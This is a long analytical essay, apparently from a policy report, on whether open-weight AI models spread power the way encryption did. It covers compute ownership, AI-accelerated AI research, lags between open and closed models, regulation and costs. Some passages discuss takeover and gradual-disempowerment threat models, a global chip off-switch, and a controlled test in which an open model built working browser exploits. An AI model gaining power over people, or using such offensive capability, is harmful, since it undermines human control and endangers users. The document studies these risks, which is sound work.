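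The objection he found most convincing was that these defenses might take decades to build, while dangerous AI might arrive within a few years. He offered two ways to gain time. The first was legal liability for people who use AI to cause harm, and possibly for the companies that develop it or offer it as a service. He also suggested making owners liable when an AI system takes over their equipment and uses it to cause a disaster, which would give a power company, for instance, a strong reason to secure its computers.

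The second is a way to pause AI around the world if liability isn't enough. To keep running, industrial AI chips would need new digital signatures every week from three international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties. The signatures would authorize either all the chips or none, so if any of the three bodies refused to sign, every chip would stop. The aim would be to cut the world's compute by 90–99% for a year or two. Laptops and other consumer devices would be exempt.

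Tim May would probably have hated this proposal, since it builds an off switch into the most important machines and gives official bodies the keys. Buterin accepts a choke point that applies equally to everyone, including armies, because he thinks the alternatives are worse. The pause would not last, because he estimates that a laptop will probably be able to do in five years whatever a supercomputer can do today. The defenses would have to be ready by then.

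Buterin's more recent proposals also combine wide access with central checks. EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026) reports that they include broader access to open-weight models and splitting up a model's weights. EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026) also describes cryptographic checks and international oversight.

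Defensive projects have to compete for money with more profitable work. Buterin acknowledges that minimizing central control makes many ordinary business models difficult, and that the leading projects in most of these fields are proprietary. He has spent years designing ways to fund work that benefits everyone but is hard to sell. DigiCash and PGP both suffered from this funding problem, and d/acc needs to solve it in medicine and public health as well as software.

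### Losing influence without a coup

Even if open models are excellent, defenses hold and nobody seizes power, people could still lose control, as Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Institutions serve people partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. If AI can do more of this work at lower cost, institutions will have less reason to care what people want, even if every law and election stays in place.

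Competition would push people to hand decisions to AI. For example, ten accounting firms in a town might all use the same open model. One accountant reads every tax return before she sends it, while her rivals let the model file returns unread, so they charge half as much and finish in a day. She owns her model and it does exactly what she asks, but that doesn't help her compete, because her rivals have it too. She has to stop checking its work or lose her clients. When thousands of businesses and government departments face the same choice, people end up making few of the decisions.

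The effects could spread from the economy to politics. The cypherpunks failed to deprive governments of tax revenue largely because employers report people's wages. Depending on taxes from those wages also gives governments a reason to keep people employed, educated and reasonably content. A government that got most of its revenue from highly automated companies would have less reason to do so, and those companies could use their wealth to influence its laws. Kulveit and colleagues expect such changes to reinforce one another, even without a conspiracy or an AI system suddenly turning on its makers.

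Zuckerberg's plan depends on the same competition. He wants people and businesses to have many different agents that "check and compete with each other" as participants in an economy do. This might stop any single agent from taking over, but it doesn't ensure that people stay in charge of the system as a whole. He argues that compute will always be limited, so it will go to valuable inventions rather than to replacing workers. But even if people always have useful work, it may not pay enough to live on.

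He also argues that billions of people will adopt personal agents only if they trust them, so wide adoption would mean that developers had worked out how to make AI pursue its users' goals. Messaging apps give little support for this, since people mostly chose the ones their friends used. An agent could be popular, and even helpful for years, without being safe to put in charge of someone's affairs. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, asked Chan and Ortutay why Meta thought anyone could control "something exponentially smarter, faster, and more capable".

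Buterin takes this danger more seriously. He admits that decentralization without defense has no good answer to AI systems gaining power over humanity. He wants developers to build "mecha suits for the human mind", tools that extend what a person can do and keep responding to that person, rather than agents that act on their own for long periods. Later, he hopes, devices that connect brains to computers will bring people and AI closer together. Liability for users would encourage developers to build such tools. But the accountant who supervises her model would still be slower than rivals who don't, so the penalties would have to outweigh what those rivals gain by leaving their models unsupervised.

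In *On Democratizing ASI to Preserve Civil Liberties*, Dickens (2026) would prefer to pause the development of the most advanced AI, but he considers what might work without a pause. He thinks people might keep their freedoms if everyone had a personal AI to protect their interests. He doesn't expect this to happen by itself, and he warns that spreading the technology would increase the risk of catastrophe from competition. Someone would have to manage a gradual process that kept power balanced at every stage, and the governments and companies that already controlled the most powerful AI would be best placed to do so.

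## Is cryptography a fair precedent for AI?

Cryptography's history is a good guide to whether governments can get rid of software that people want to copy, but a much worse guide to who will gain power from AI. Encryption lets someone with a cheap phone keep a message secret from an intelligence agency, because the agency's extra computers barely help it find the key. In AI, extra computers usually do help, so whoever has more of them keeps an advantage.

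### Why a bigger computer doesn't beat a longer key

In late 1995 the Business Software Alliance, an industry group, hired seven cryptographers and computer scientists, including Whitfield Diffie and Ron Rivest, to work out how long businesses' encryption keys needed to be. They apparently did this at a one-day meeting in Chicago, according to IEEE's *Minimal key lengths for symmetric ciphers for commercial security* (1996). The answer suited software companies, which wanted to export stronger products, but anyone could check the arithmetic.

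In *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security* (1996), Blaze, Diffie and colleagues estimated what it would cost an attacker to build machines that try one key after another. The table below gives the average time to find a key. The 40-bit time for the largest budget and the last column, which covers the 128-bit keys that PGP used, are calculated from their figures for 56-bit keys.

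| Attacker's budget | 40-bit key | 56-bit key | 128-bit key |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 12 minutes | 1.5 years | 7 × 10²¹ years |
| $300,000 | 0.18 seconds | 3 hours | 2 × 10¹⁸ years |
| $10 million | 0.005 seconds | 6 minutes | 5 × 10¹⁶ years |
| $300 million | 0.0002 seconds | 12 seconds | 2 × 10¹⁵ years |

More money makes the two shorter keys much faster to break, but it doesn't make breaking the 128-bit key practical, because even the $300 million machine would need more than 100,000 times the age of the universe. Each added bit doubles the attacker's work, so a 128-bit key takes 2⁸⁸ (about 3 × 10²⁶) times as much searching as a 40-bit one. The person using the longer key needs only a little more computing.

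Faster chips make little difference here. Blaze and colleagues assumed that the computing power available at a given price would double every 18 months, and calculated that 14 extra bits would cover 20 years of progress. At that rate, $300 million would now buy a machine more than a million times faster than it would have then, but the machine would still take about a billion years to find a 128-bit key.

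This assumes that nobody finds a shortcut. Public-key systems such as RSA do have shortcuts, which is why they need much longer keys and why a large enough quantum computer would break them. An agency can also avoid attacking the cipher at all, because it is, in the words of the 1996 report, "easier to walk around a tree than climb up and down it". Encryption therefore gives the weaker side a great advantage only against a search for the key, but nothing in AI gives the weaker side a comparable advantage.

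### What more compute buys in AI

Developers have found that a model's errors in predicting text fall fairly steadily as they use more compute to train it, but each further improvement of the same size takes several times as much compute as the last. A developer with a tenth of the compute can therefore make a model that is much more than a tenth as useful. But if both developers increase their compute tenfold, the one with more still has ten times as much and will probably still have the better model. The one with less has no easy countermeasure like adding a few bits to a key.

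By about 2025, the largest AI training runs had reached 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. An Nvidia H100, the standard AI chip of the time, could sustain about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. One chip would need 2.5 × 10¹¹ seconds, or about 7,900 years, to complete a run of that size. Finishing in three months would take about 32,000 chips.

Those numbers are already out of date. The developers of the leading closed models rarely publish how much compute they use, but outside estimates put the largest runs of 2026 at around 10²⁷ operations. If a newer chip sustains 10¹⁵ operations a second, one chip would take about 32,000 years to complete such a run, and 100,000 chips would take about four months. At an assumed $3 an hour for each chip, the run would cost more than $800 million. Chips improved, but leading runs moved further out of an individual's reach because the biggest developers also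 bought the better chips and used them for bigger runs.

The comparison with PGP works best for running a finished model, which takes far less compute than training one. A person can download a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to make and use it without paying any of that. But compute still matters after the download, because it lets someone run more copies or give each copy longer to work on a problem. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford's remark that AI companies use their models with "like 10,000x more compute" than the public does. That is a loose figure from a social media post, but some individual researchers do use very large amounts. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that bills for coding agents reached $23,000 a day for OpenAI's heaviest users, enough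 to pay for more than nine years of a $200-a-month subscription.

### Who owns the chips?

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. Its data don't cover every chip, and it compares chips by their top speed, which doesn't always match how useful they are. Small errors of that kind wouldn't change the overall result.

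Five owners are still better than one, because a startup that Amazon turns away can try Microsoft. Epoch AI also thinks most AI compute probably doesn't go to the top AI labs, which leaves a lot that others could rent. But it expects the top labs' share to grow much larger within a few years, and their spending is growing fast. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. In June, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projected that the biggest cloud and internet companies would make capital investments of $770 billion this year and over $1 trillion next year.

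The supply chain behind these companies is even narrower. Google holds about a quarter of all the AI compute sold since 2022, and about three-quarters of that compute comes from chips Google designed, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* The other big owners rely mainly on Nvidia. Epoch AI also notes that Nvidia's top four or five customers have provided about half of its data center revenue. TSMC in Taiwan makes the most advanced chips for both Nvidia and Google, and it needs machines that only ASML in the Netherlands sells. Three firms make nearly all the fast memory that goes with the chips.

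These are choke points, and some are already under strain. *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom* (Klein, 2026) described supplies of AI chips and memory as tight in November. In a shortage, a supplier can choose whom to serve first, and a customer spending billions of dollars is likely to be served before a university or a group of volunteers.

Governments can use choke points too. The American export limits of the 1990s failed to keep encryption from foreigners partly because hundreds of foreign companies could write it themselves. Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. These limits are much easier to enforce, because a chip factory can't be copied the way encryption code was, by printing it in a book and scanning it in Norway. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the AI compute delivered since 2022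 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. American companies' huge budgets must explain much of that gap, so it isn't a reliable measure of the controls' effect.

### When AI speeds up AI research

A leading lab can also use its best model to help build the next one. It can start before releasing the model, an advantage that The Rundown AI emphasized in its coverage of OpenAI's research. If the new model is better at research, the one after it may arrive sooner, and a small lead could grow. In cryptography, by contrast, owning a good cipher didn't help anyone invent a better one.

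Until recently this worry was mostly theoretical. In the autumn of 2026 METR, which tests AI models and their risks, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the speed-up on the main benchmark measure as 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

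METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration and was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain it. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate varies from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other labs' models. Tasks with clear answers may also be easier to speed up than the rest of research. Still, the evidence is better than anything available in late September, when Naam (2026) made the skeptics' case in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*.

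Outsiders can't check most of the argument. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". In cryptography, publication helped everyone, since a cipher that many experts have tried and failed to break is safer to use. But Anthropic apparently believes its methods would help rivals catch up, and keeping them secret protects its lead.

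OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published two weeks later, gives the company's own figures. In October its agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without human help, up from 23% in March, where the hours are how long a person would take. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that the figure for four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users. OpenAI's staff were also running more experiments each, but they had more compute as well, so it is hard to say how much of that increase the agents caused.

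Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling the speed of the researchers. She works at METR but had no part in the assessment. Her reasoning has three steps:

1. Progress comes partly from better methods and partly from more training compute. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve about two to three times as fast to double the total.
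2. Researchers must test their ideas, and tests need compute. In a simple model where labor and compute for experiments matter equally, the speed of discovery grows with the square root of labor. Doubling it takes four times the labor, and tripling it takes nine times.
3. Good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so the boost has to keep growing. Cotra's rough guess is that Anthropic's researchers now work about ten times as fast as they would without AI.

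Her model also implies that AI researchers don't make compute less important. Suppose a public project had AI researchers as good and as numerous as Anthropic's but only 1% of its compute for experiments. The square root of 1% is 10%, so the project would discover new methods at a tenth of the speed. Linch (2026) makes the same point in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, writing that every experiment draws on "the same limited computing power".

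How much a lead would widen depends on whether the followers speed up too. Suppose the open models are four months behind, about what Epoch AI measured in the first half of 2026. If the leader doubles its pace and the followers don't, then in a year the leader makes what would have been 24 months of progress at the old rate, while the followers make 12. The gap grows from four months' worth of progress to 16. If everyone doubles their pace, it stays at four. METR examined only one company, so we can't tell from its report which case is closer to the truth.

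### What helps the followers

The cost of reaching any given level of ability keeps falling. Emberson reports in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that total computing capacity from AI chips has grown by about 3.3 times a year since 2022. Newer hardware also gets more out of each unit of raw compute. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in one year while raw compute grew 2.6 times. Researchers also keep finding ways to train an equally good model with less compute. If the cost of matching today's $800 million training run fell by two-thirds every year, it would be about $10 million in four years. A rich university could afford that, but the model it trained would only match the ability of models from four years earlier.

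Distillation, or training on a stronger model's output, can save a follower much of the wait. It is cheaper than starting from scratch because the stronger model's developer has already done the trial and error. But a follower can't get ahead this way, and it needs access to the stronger model, so outsiders can't distill a lab's best model if the lab uses it only internally.

For many tasks, nobody needs the best model. Once a model can explain a lease correctly, a better one adds little for a tenant who wants to know when the rent is due. But if she takes her landlord to court and his lawyers have a much stronger model, the difference may matter a great deal. The argument for open AI is strongest for the first kind of task, where one person's success doesn't depend on someone else's failure.

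A model that is only "good enough" can also be dangerous. In a controlled test that Bogaart and colleagues describe, an open-weight Chinese model called GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It studied security fixes that had not yet reached users and worked out how to exploit the flaws they repaired. An attacker can do this without the world's best model if he strikes before people update their browsers.

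Open models also hold down what the leading companies can charge. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, thinks "fierce competition from open source" is likely to keep the price of AI below its real value to customers. This clearly benefits customers, and it slightly weakens the leading companies because, as Todd also notes, their revenue pays for more compute. The effect has been small so far, given how fast their spending on compute has grown.

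### Where the comparison with PGP works

An open-weight model spreads much as PGP did, through easily made copies that nobody can recall. Officials raise the same objection as in the 1990s, that criminals and hostile countries will get it too. The Firefox test suggests that they have a stronger case this time, because a model can help an attacker break into a system, while encryption can only hide the attacker's plans.

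AI is in one respect easier to spread than PGP and ecash were, because a person can use an AI model alone. Those tools were useless until other people adopted them too.

Copies of encryption software and AI models age very differently. AES, a cipher the American government adopted in 2001, still protects much of the world's internet traffic, and a copy from that year would be as hard to break today as a new one. An AI model from 2023 also works as well as it ever did, but newer models are so much better that few people would choose it for difficult work. Programmers could read PGP's source code and repair it themselves. They can retrain a downloaded AI model for a new purpose, but they can't build a leading one from scratch without a great deal of compute. The claim that copies will survive is probably as true of open models as it was of encryption, but it matters less for models because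 people who want to keep up need a steady supply of new ones.

### How much can one movement prove?

Even if the two technologies were more alike, the cypherpunks would be only one case. Suppose someone starts out treating every rate at which decentralizing technologies weaken large institutions, from 0 to 100%, as equally likely. She would give the next such technology a 50% chance of doing so. Laplace's rule of succession updates that estimate by adding one to the number of successes and two to the number of cases, then dividing the first by the second. If she counts the cypherpunks as a failure, her estimate falls to (0 + 1) ÷ (1 + 2), or 33%, which is useful evidence but not enough to settle an argument.

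The choice of case matters at least as much. People compare AI with cryptography partly because the cypherpunks wrote memorable forecasts. Someone who started from Linux, email and the web instead might be far more hopeful. The same formula would give 80% if she counted all three as successes and 20% if she counted them as failures. All three worked, survived and spread, so her estimate depends almost entirely on how she scores the power claim.

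Linux, the free operating system that Linus Torvalds released in 1991, may be the most encouraging of the three. It runs all of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers and, through Android, most of its smartphones. Anyone can use it without paying a license fee or asking permission. But Google largely decides how Android works on most people's phones, and a few cloud companies rent out many of the world's Linux servers. Linux could grow through thousands of small contributions because one programmer with a laptop could fix a fault for everyone. A comparable contribution to training an AI model would be computing time, which somebody has to pay for again with every new model.

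Anyone can run an email server, but most people use one of a few large providers. Users still have some independence, because people who own a domain name can switch providers and keep their address. Open models that several companies host could give AI customers similar independence.

The web probably did more than any of these to help individuals. After CERN, the European physics laboratory, gave up its rights to the web's software in 1993, anyone could publish to the world without asking a newspaper or a broadcaster. Readers then needed help finding things, and Google came to handle about nine in ten searches. The web became concentrated only after it had spread, and it did so in search, a service its inventors hadn't built. AI was more concentrated from the start, because the five companies that own most of the chips were very large before most people had heard of an open-weight model.

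## Do open-weight models spread power or only access?

Open-weight models have given many people access to AI that is a few months behind the best they could rent. These models have done less to spread power, because a few companies decide whether there will be a next model, and the strongest open models need computers that few users own.

### How far behind are they?

For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model and found the last date on which no closed model was clearly better. It compared the models on its own index, which combines many tests. On 20 April, for example, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.6, which scored about 152. OpenAI's GPT-5, from the previous August, scored 150, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from November, scored 153. Three days after Kimi K2.6 came out, OpenAI released a model that scored 159.

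Epoch AI found that open models lagged by an average of four months, counting an open model as caught up even when the scores were too close to call. The average would have been six months if the open model had needed the higher score.

Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) makes a similar comparison for 3 December. The best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that a closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, and it grew by a day every day because no better open model appeared. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, had been released two days earlier and was 177 days behind.

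The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates the gap between open-weight and frontier models in hacking ability, using 70 short tasks and a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a later estimate of this gap, along with Epoch's earlier estimates for general ability.

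| Period | Ability | Average or estimated lag | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2023 to October 2025 | General | 3 months | Epoch AI |
| Most of 2025 | Hacking | 6–10 months | AISI |
| January to May 2026 | General | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Summer 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months | AISI |
| October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months | Epoch AI |
| 3 December 2026 | General | 3 months | Raschka |

The methods differ too much for the small changes to be meaningful. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) reports that Epoch AI put the lag at 5 to 22 months in 2024, depending on the task, so open models have probably narrowed the gap somewhat since then. But there is no sign that they will soon match closed models.

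### Why the true gap is probably larger

Developers can tune a model to do well on public tests. DeepSeek's own results put its V4 Pro model about two months behind the best American models in April 2026. CAISI, the US government's center for testing AI, found a lag of about eight months, using tests it chose before seeing any results, including two that were not public. On GPQA, a public set of difficult science questions, DeepSeek's model scored 90% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On an unpublished test of rewriting programs in a different language, they scored 44% and 78%. CAISI's overall scores imply that GPT-5.5 would have about a 93% chance of completing a task that DeepSeek's model had an even chance of completing.

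*How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, found a similar difference, with open models 8–10 months behind on private tests and 4–6 months behind on public ones. But CAISI (2026) judged GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, to be about as capable as a closed model released only six months earlier.

All of these comparisons count from the day a company releases a closed model, but its staff may have been using the model long before. If a lab finishes a model in January and releases it in April, and an open model matches it in July, the published lag is three months, but the lab's researchers had the model for six months before anyone could download its equal. Labs also hold some models back, though even that may not keep an ability scarce for long. In September, an American AI developer reported that Z.ai's newest open model could build complete hacking tools about as well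 as Mythos Preview, which its makers had judged five months earlier to be too dangerous for general release.

People also rarely run the best open model on their own computers. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so at one byte each it would need six of the 512-gigabyte desktops that Meta recommends for its own large model. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the models that fit on different machines, using an index on which the best closed model scores about 60. The best model that fits on a single server scores 10 points below the top, and the best that fits on a single graphics chip scores 23 points below. Someone who wants complete independence from cloud companies therefore gives up more than a few months of progress.

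### Who uses them?

In November 2026 the Republican chairmen of two House committees published the results of a seven-month investigation into American firms that use Chinese open models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that companies ranging from startups to the Fortune 500 were choosing these models because the models were cheap, easy to adapt and competitive with leading American systems.

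Airbnb, one of three firms that the committees studied closely, uses versions of Alibaba's Qwen models in an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Another version summarizes about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) adds that the delivery company DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models. Neither firm had paid a Chinese developer anything, so sales figures would not have shown any of this use.

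Surveys and traffic counts also show heavy use of open models. SlashData's May 2026 survey with Mozilla found that 79% of developers adding AI to their software used open models and 71% used closed ones, with many using both. But only 51% of those using open models had them running in a finished product, compared with 63% of those using closed models. Large companies were much more likely than small ones to have finished products running on closed models, but size made little difference with open ones. The developers complained more about computing costs, security and maintenance than about the models' abilities.

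On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, eight of the ten most-used models in August 2026 had open weights, and Chinese companies built seven of those eight. This ranking overstates how common open models are. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, rejected OpenRouter as a measure because its users are a limited group who tend to want models they can't easily get elsewhere. *State of AI* (2026), a study of OpenRouter traffic, suggests as a rule of thumb that closed models get the high-value tasks and open models get large volumes of lower-value work.

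Longpre and colleagues studied records of 2.2 billion downloads from 2020 to 2025 on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. They counted each user only once a day so that automated programs would not distort the results. Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI accounted for 40–60% of downloads. Since then, the share going to developers outside the top 20 has risen from about 20% to more than half. This is the best evidence that openness spreads more than access, since thousands of people now make models that others want. But a download of a small image model counts as much as one of Kimi K3, and many of the new developers adapt or shrink models that large companies trained.

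### What does "open" leave in the same hands?

In the 2024 Nature paper *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*, David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West argued that people were applying ideas from open-source software to AI, which is quite different. Anyone with a laptop can rebuild a free program from its source code, but building an AI system also takes data, low-paid workers to label the data and rate the model's answers, software frameworks, and enormous computing power. A few companies dominate the supply of most of these.

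They accepted that the most open systems let people inspect, reuse and extend a model, but concluded that openness alone does not reduce the concentration of power and may even help large companies. Meta created PyTorch, the framework that most AI researchers use, so models that outsiders build with it fit easily into Meta's systems. Companies can also call themselves open to win lighter regulation.

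Most of the evidence since 2024 supports them on who pays for open models. Mozilla estimates that open models account for about a third of the world's AI use but only 4% of the revenue. On those figures, a closed model earns about twelve times as much as an open one for the same amount of use. An open model's developer therefore usually needs another source of money, such as Amazon's cloud computing or Meta's advertising. The House Homeland Security Committee reports that leading Chinese developers are losing a lot of money and rely on state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidized computing.

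The companies that pay to train open-weight models can stop releasing them. Alibaba gives away many Qwen models but, according to Epoch AI's list, has kept others, including Qwen3-Max, on its own servers. The House Homeland Security Committee notes that new Chinese licenses require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreigners' access to its most advanced models. If every developer stopped releasing weights tomorrow, an open model that is three months behind today would be fifteen months behind in a year, assuming progress continued at the same rate.

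Many users of open models also depend on a hosting company. According to Bot Mutiny, Airbnb runs its Qwen models on an American service provider's computers. That keeps customers' data away from Alibaba, but Airbnb now depends on the provider instead. Moonshot had to stop taking new subscriptions temporarily after it launched Kimi K3 because it could not meet demand.

The stock market's reaction to Kimi K3 in July 2026 roughly indicates which companies investors expected it to hurt. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, compared share prices over the three days around the announcement. Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) fell 35% and MiniMax, another Chinese lab, 17%, while Alphabet fell 6.5% and Microsoft 0.5%. Other news, including a renewed conflict between the United States and Iran, also moved prices that week, so Taboga doesn't attribute these declines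 to Kimi K3 alone. He concludes that open models shift profits within the industry without eliminating them. Large companies keep their customers, data and servers, while small labs that sell little besides a model are exposed.

Developers are also publishing less about how they make their models. In 2022, 79% of the downloads that Longpre and colleagues studied were of models whose developers disclosed the available training data. By 2025, the share had fallen to 39%. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open source, asks for information about training data. Mozilla checked sixteen notable open releases in August 2026, and none included the information it asks for. Without this information, outsiders can't rebuild a model, find out whose work went into it, or check whether its training data included the questions on a test.

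### What users gain anyway

Defenders of open models can accept nearly all of that and still say that Widder, Whittaker and West undervalue what users get. An open model limits what its developer can charge. In August 2026 DeepSeek raised the price of its models' output to between 2.3 and 4.6 times the old level. But other companies can host the same weights, so, as Taboga points out, the cost of renting chips limits the price. Mozilla reports that the lowest price for the abilities of GPT-4, OpenAI's best model in 2023, fell by a factor of about 60 in 45 months. Some of that drop came from better chips and methods rather than from open models.

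Users can also keep a version they like, along with the instructions they have tested on it. AISI is concerned about what criminals will do with open models, but it lists among their benefits a dependable base that nobody can change or withdraw. Some of its safety researchers need a model's weights for their work. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* also cites privacy and the ability to audit and modify a model among the reasons for the growing use of open models.

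The benefit is greatest for people whom large companies have little reason to serve. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, describes a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, under a license that keeps the recordings with the communities that provided them. Farmers in East Africa diagnose diseased cassava plants with a small model that runs on their phones without a signal. A Swiss public consortium went further and trained a national model, then released its weights, data and code. That model addresses much of the complaint about secrecy and private funding, but training it required public supercomputers.

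The AI Now Institute, which Whittaker co-founded and West helps lead, has published an argument that "meaningful openness" challenges the companies that now act as gatekeepers. This is compatible with the 2024 article, which was about openness alone. Open weights make it much easier to leave a particular company, but they give users little influence over what the whole industry builds next unless someone like the Swiss consortium pays for an alternative.

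### Can anyone take the weights back?

A developer that changes its mind can't recall a popular open-weight model. In August 2024 the company Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image model from 2022, from its page on Hugging Face, but other people put copies back. Longpre and colleagues counted downloads of newly posted models over the following year, and two of those copies made up 3.5% of the total.

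No large government has yet tried hard to restrict open-weight models. In July 2024 an agency of the US Commerce Department recommended monitoring them for danger instead of restricting them. That year California's governor vetoed a bill that would have required the developers of very powerful models to be able to shut them down, but only the copies under their own control. In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Commerce Department issued an export rule for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The rule exempted open-weight models. It also exempted any closed model less powerful than the best open one, since restricting it would achieve little when anyone could download a better model. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply.

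Under the European Union's AI Act, a developer that publishes a model's weights, design and instructions under a free and open-source license doesn't have to prepare the technical documents that other developers owe to regulators and customers. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Meta's latest open model probably doesn't qualify for this exemption, because the European Commission's guidelines exclude licenses that require some commercial users to get separate permission.

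The exemption also ends if a model poses a "systemic risk", which the law presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The Commission can also designate models below that threshold. Developers of systemic-risk models must test them for dangers and report serious incidents. Epoch AI estimates that training took 4.2 × 10²⁴ operations for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 5.8 × 10²⁴ for Kimi K2.5, so both were below the threshold. The much larger Kimi K3 may well be above it. The Commission can order a developer to withdraw or recall a model from the European market, but the developer cannot delete the copies people have already made.

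Krikorian writes that Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, a voluntary White House program reviews some closed models for hacking risks but reportedly doesn't cover open ones. The two House chairmen want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and they want the country to build competitive American open models. They warn that removing Chinese models later could take years and cost taxpayers billions, Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*.

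The chairmen compare the models to the Chinese company Huawei's telephone equipment, which Congress had to set up a $5 billion program to remove. An AI model is harder to find, because an engineer can download it once, adapt it, rename it and build it into another product without telling anyone where it came from. DoorDash estimated that it would need six months to replace one model that it had built into a larger system.

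Governments can still put pressure on the people and companies that develop, host or use the model. They can order Hugging Face to take down a file, forbid cloud companies to host it, fine a hospital or bank for using it, or require contractors to say what they run. They can also prosecute the model's developers, as they did with the developers of Tornado Cash, or limit the sale of chips. Italy's privacy regulator acted against DeepSeek's chatbot in January 2025, and the app disappeared from Italian app stores, but people in Italy could still download the weights. A determined hobbyist would get around most of these measures. A large company usually wouldn't try, because it has lawyers, auditors and a lot to lose.

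The survival claim looks strong for copies that already exist, though those copies have faced only mild opposition. It looks weaker for businesses that want to use a forbidden model openly, and weakest for future models, which a government can stop by persuading a few developers not to publish. Beijing is currently better placed to do that than Washington, because most of the strongest open models are Chinese.

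### A hospital runs its own model

A hospital uses a closed AI service to draft 100 discharge summaries a day, which doctors then check. For each draft, the model reads about 20,000 tokens (pieces of words) of notes and writes 3,000, including its reasoning. The hospital's managers worry about sending patients' records to an AI company and about what would happen if the company retired the model. They have two ways to switch to an open-weight model.

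| | Closed service | Open model on a rented server | Open model on the hospital's own server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who handles the records? | The AI company | The cloud company | The hospital |
| Who can change or retire the model? | The AI company | Nobody, if the hospital keeps a copy | Nobody |
| Who can cut off the service? | The AI company | The cloud company, but the hospital can move | No outside AI or cloud company |
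| Who repairs it at night? | The AI company | The cloud company and the hospital | The hospital |
| Who makes the next model? | The AI company | Any company that releases one | Any company that releases one |

The hospital's own server is unlikely to save money. At the July 2026 prices Taboga lists, this work would cost about $12,800 a year with Claude Fable 5, a leading closed model, and about $1,500 with a hosted copy of GLM-5.2. The $250,000 machine mentioned earlier would cost $50,000 a year, before electricity and staff. A smaller server might be enough for discharge summaries, or the hospital could use the large one for other work too. Otherwise, the hospital would be paying the difference mostly for privacy and control.

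The hospital would also take on work that the closed service had included. Mozilla notes that closed services usually come with arrangements for complying with HIPAA, the American law on the privacy of medical records. The hospital would have to limit who can see the server's logs, install security updates and keep a spare machine. Because a summary that leaves out an allergy could kill someone, the hospital would also need to test the model on its own records, especially long ones. In one test of finding several facts in a million tokens of text, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded 89% of the time and DeepSeek V4 Pro 41%.

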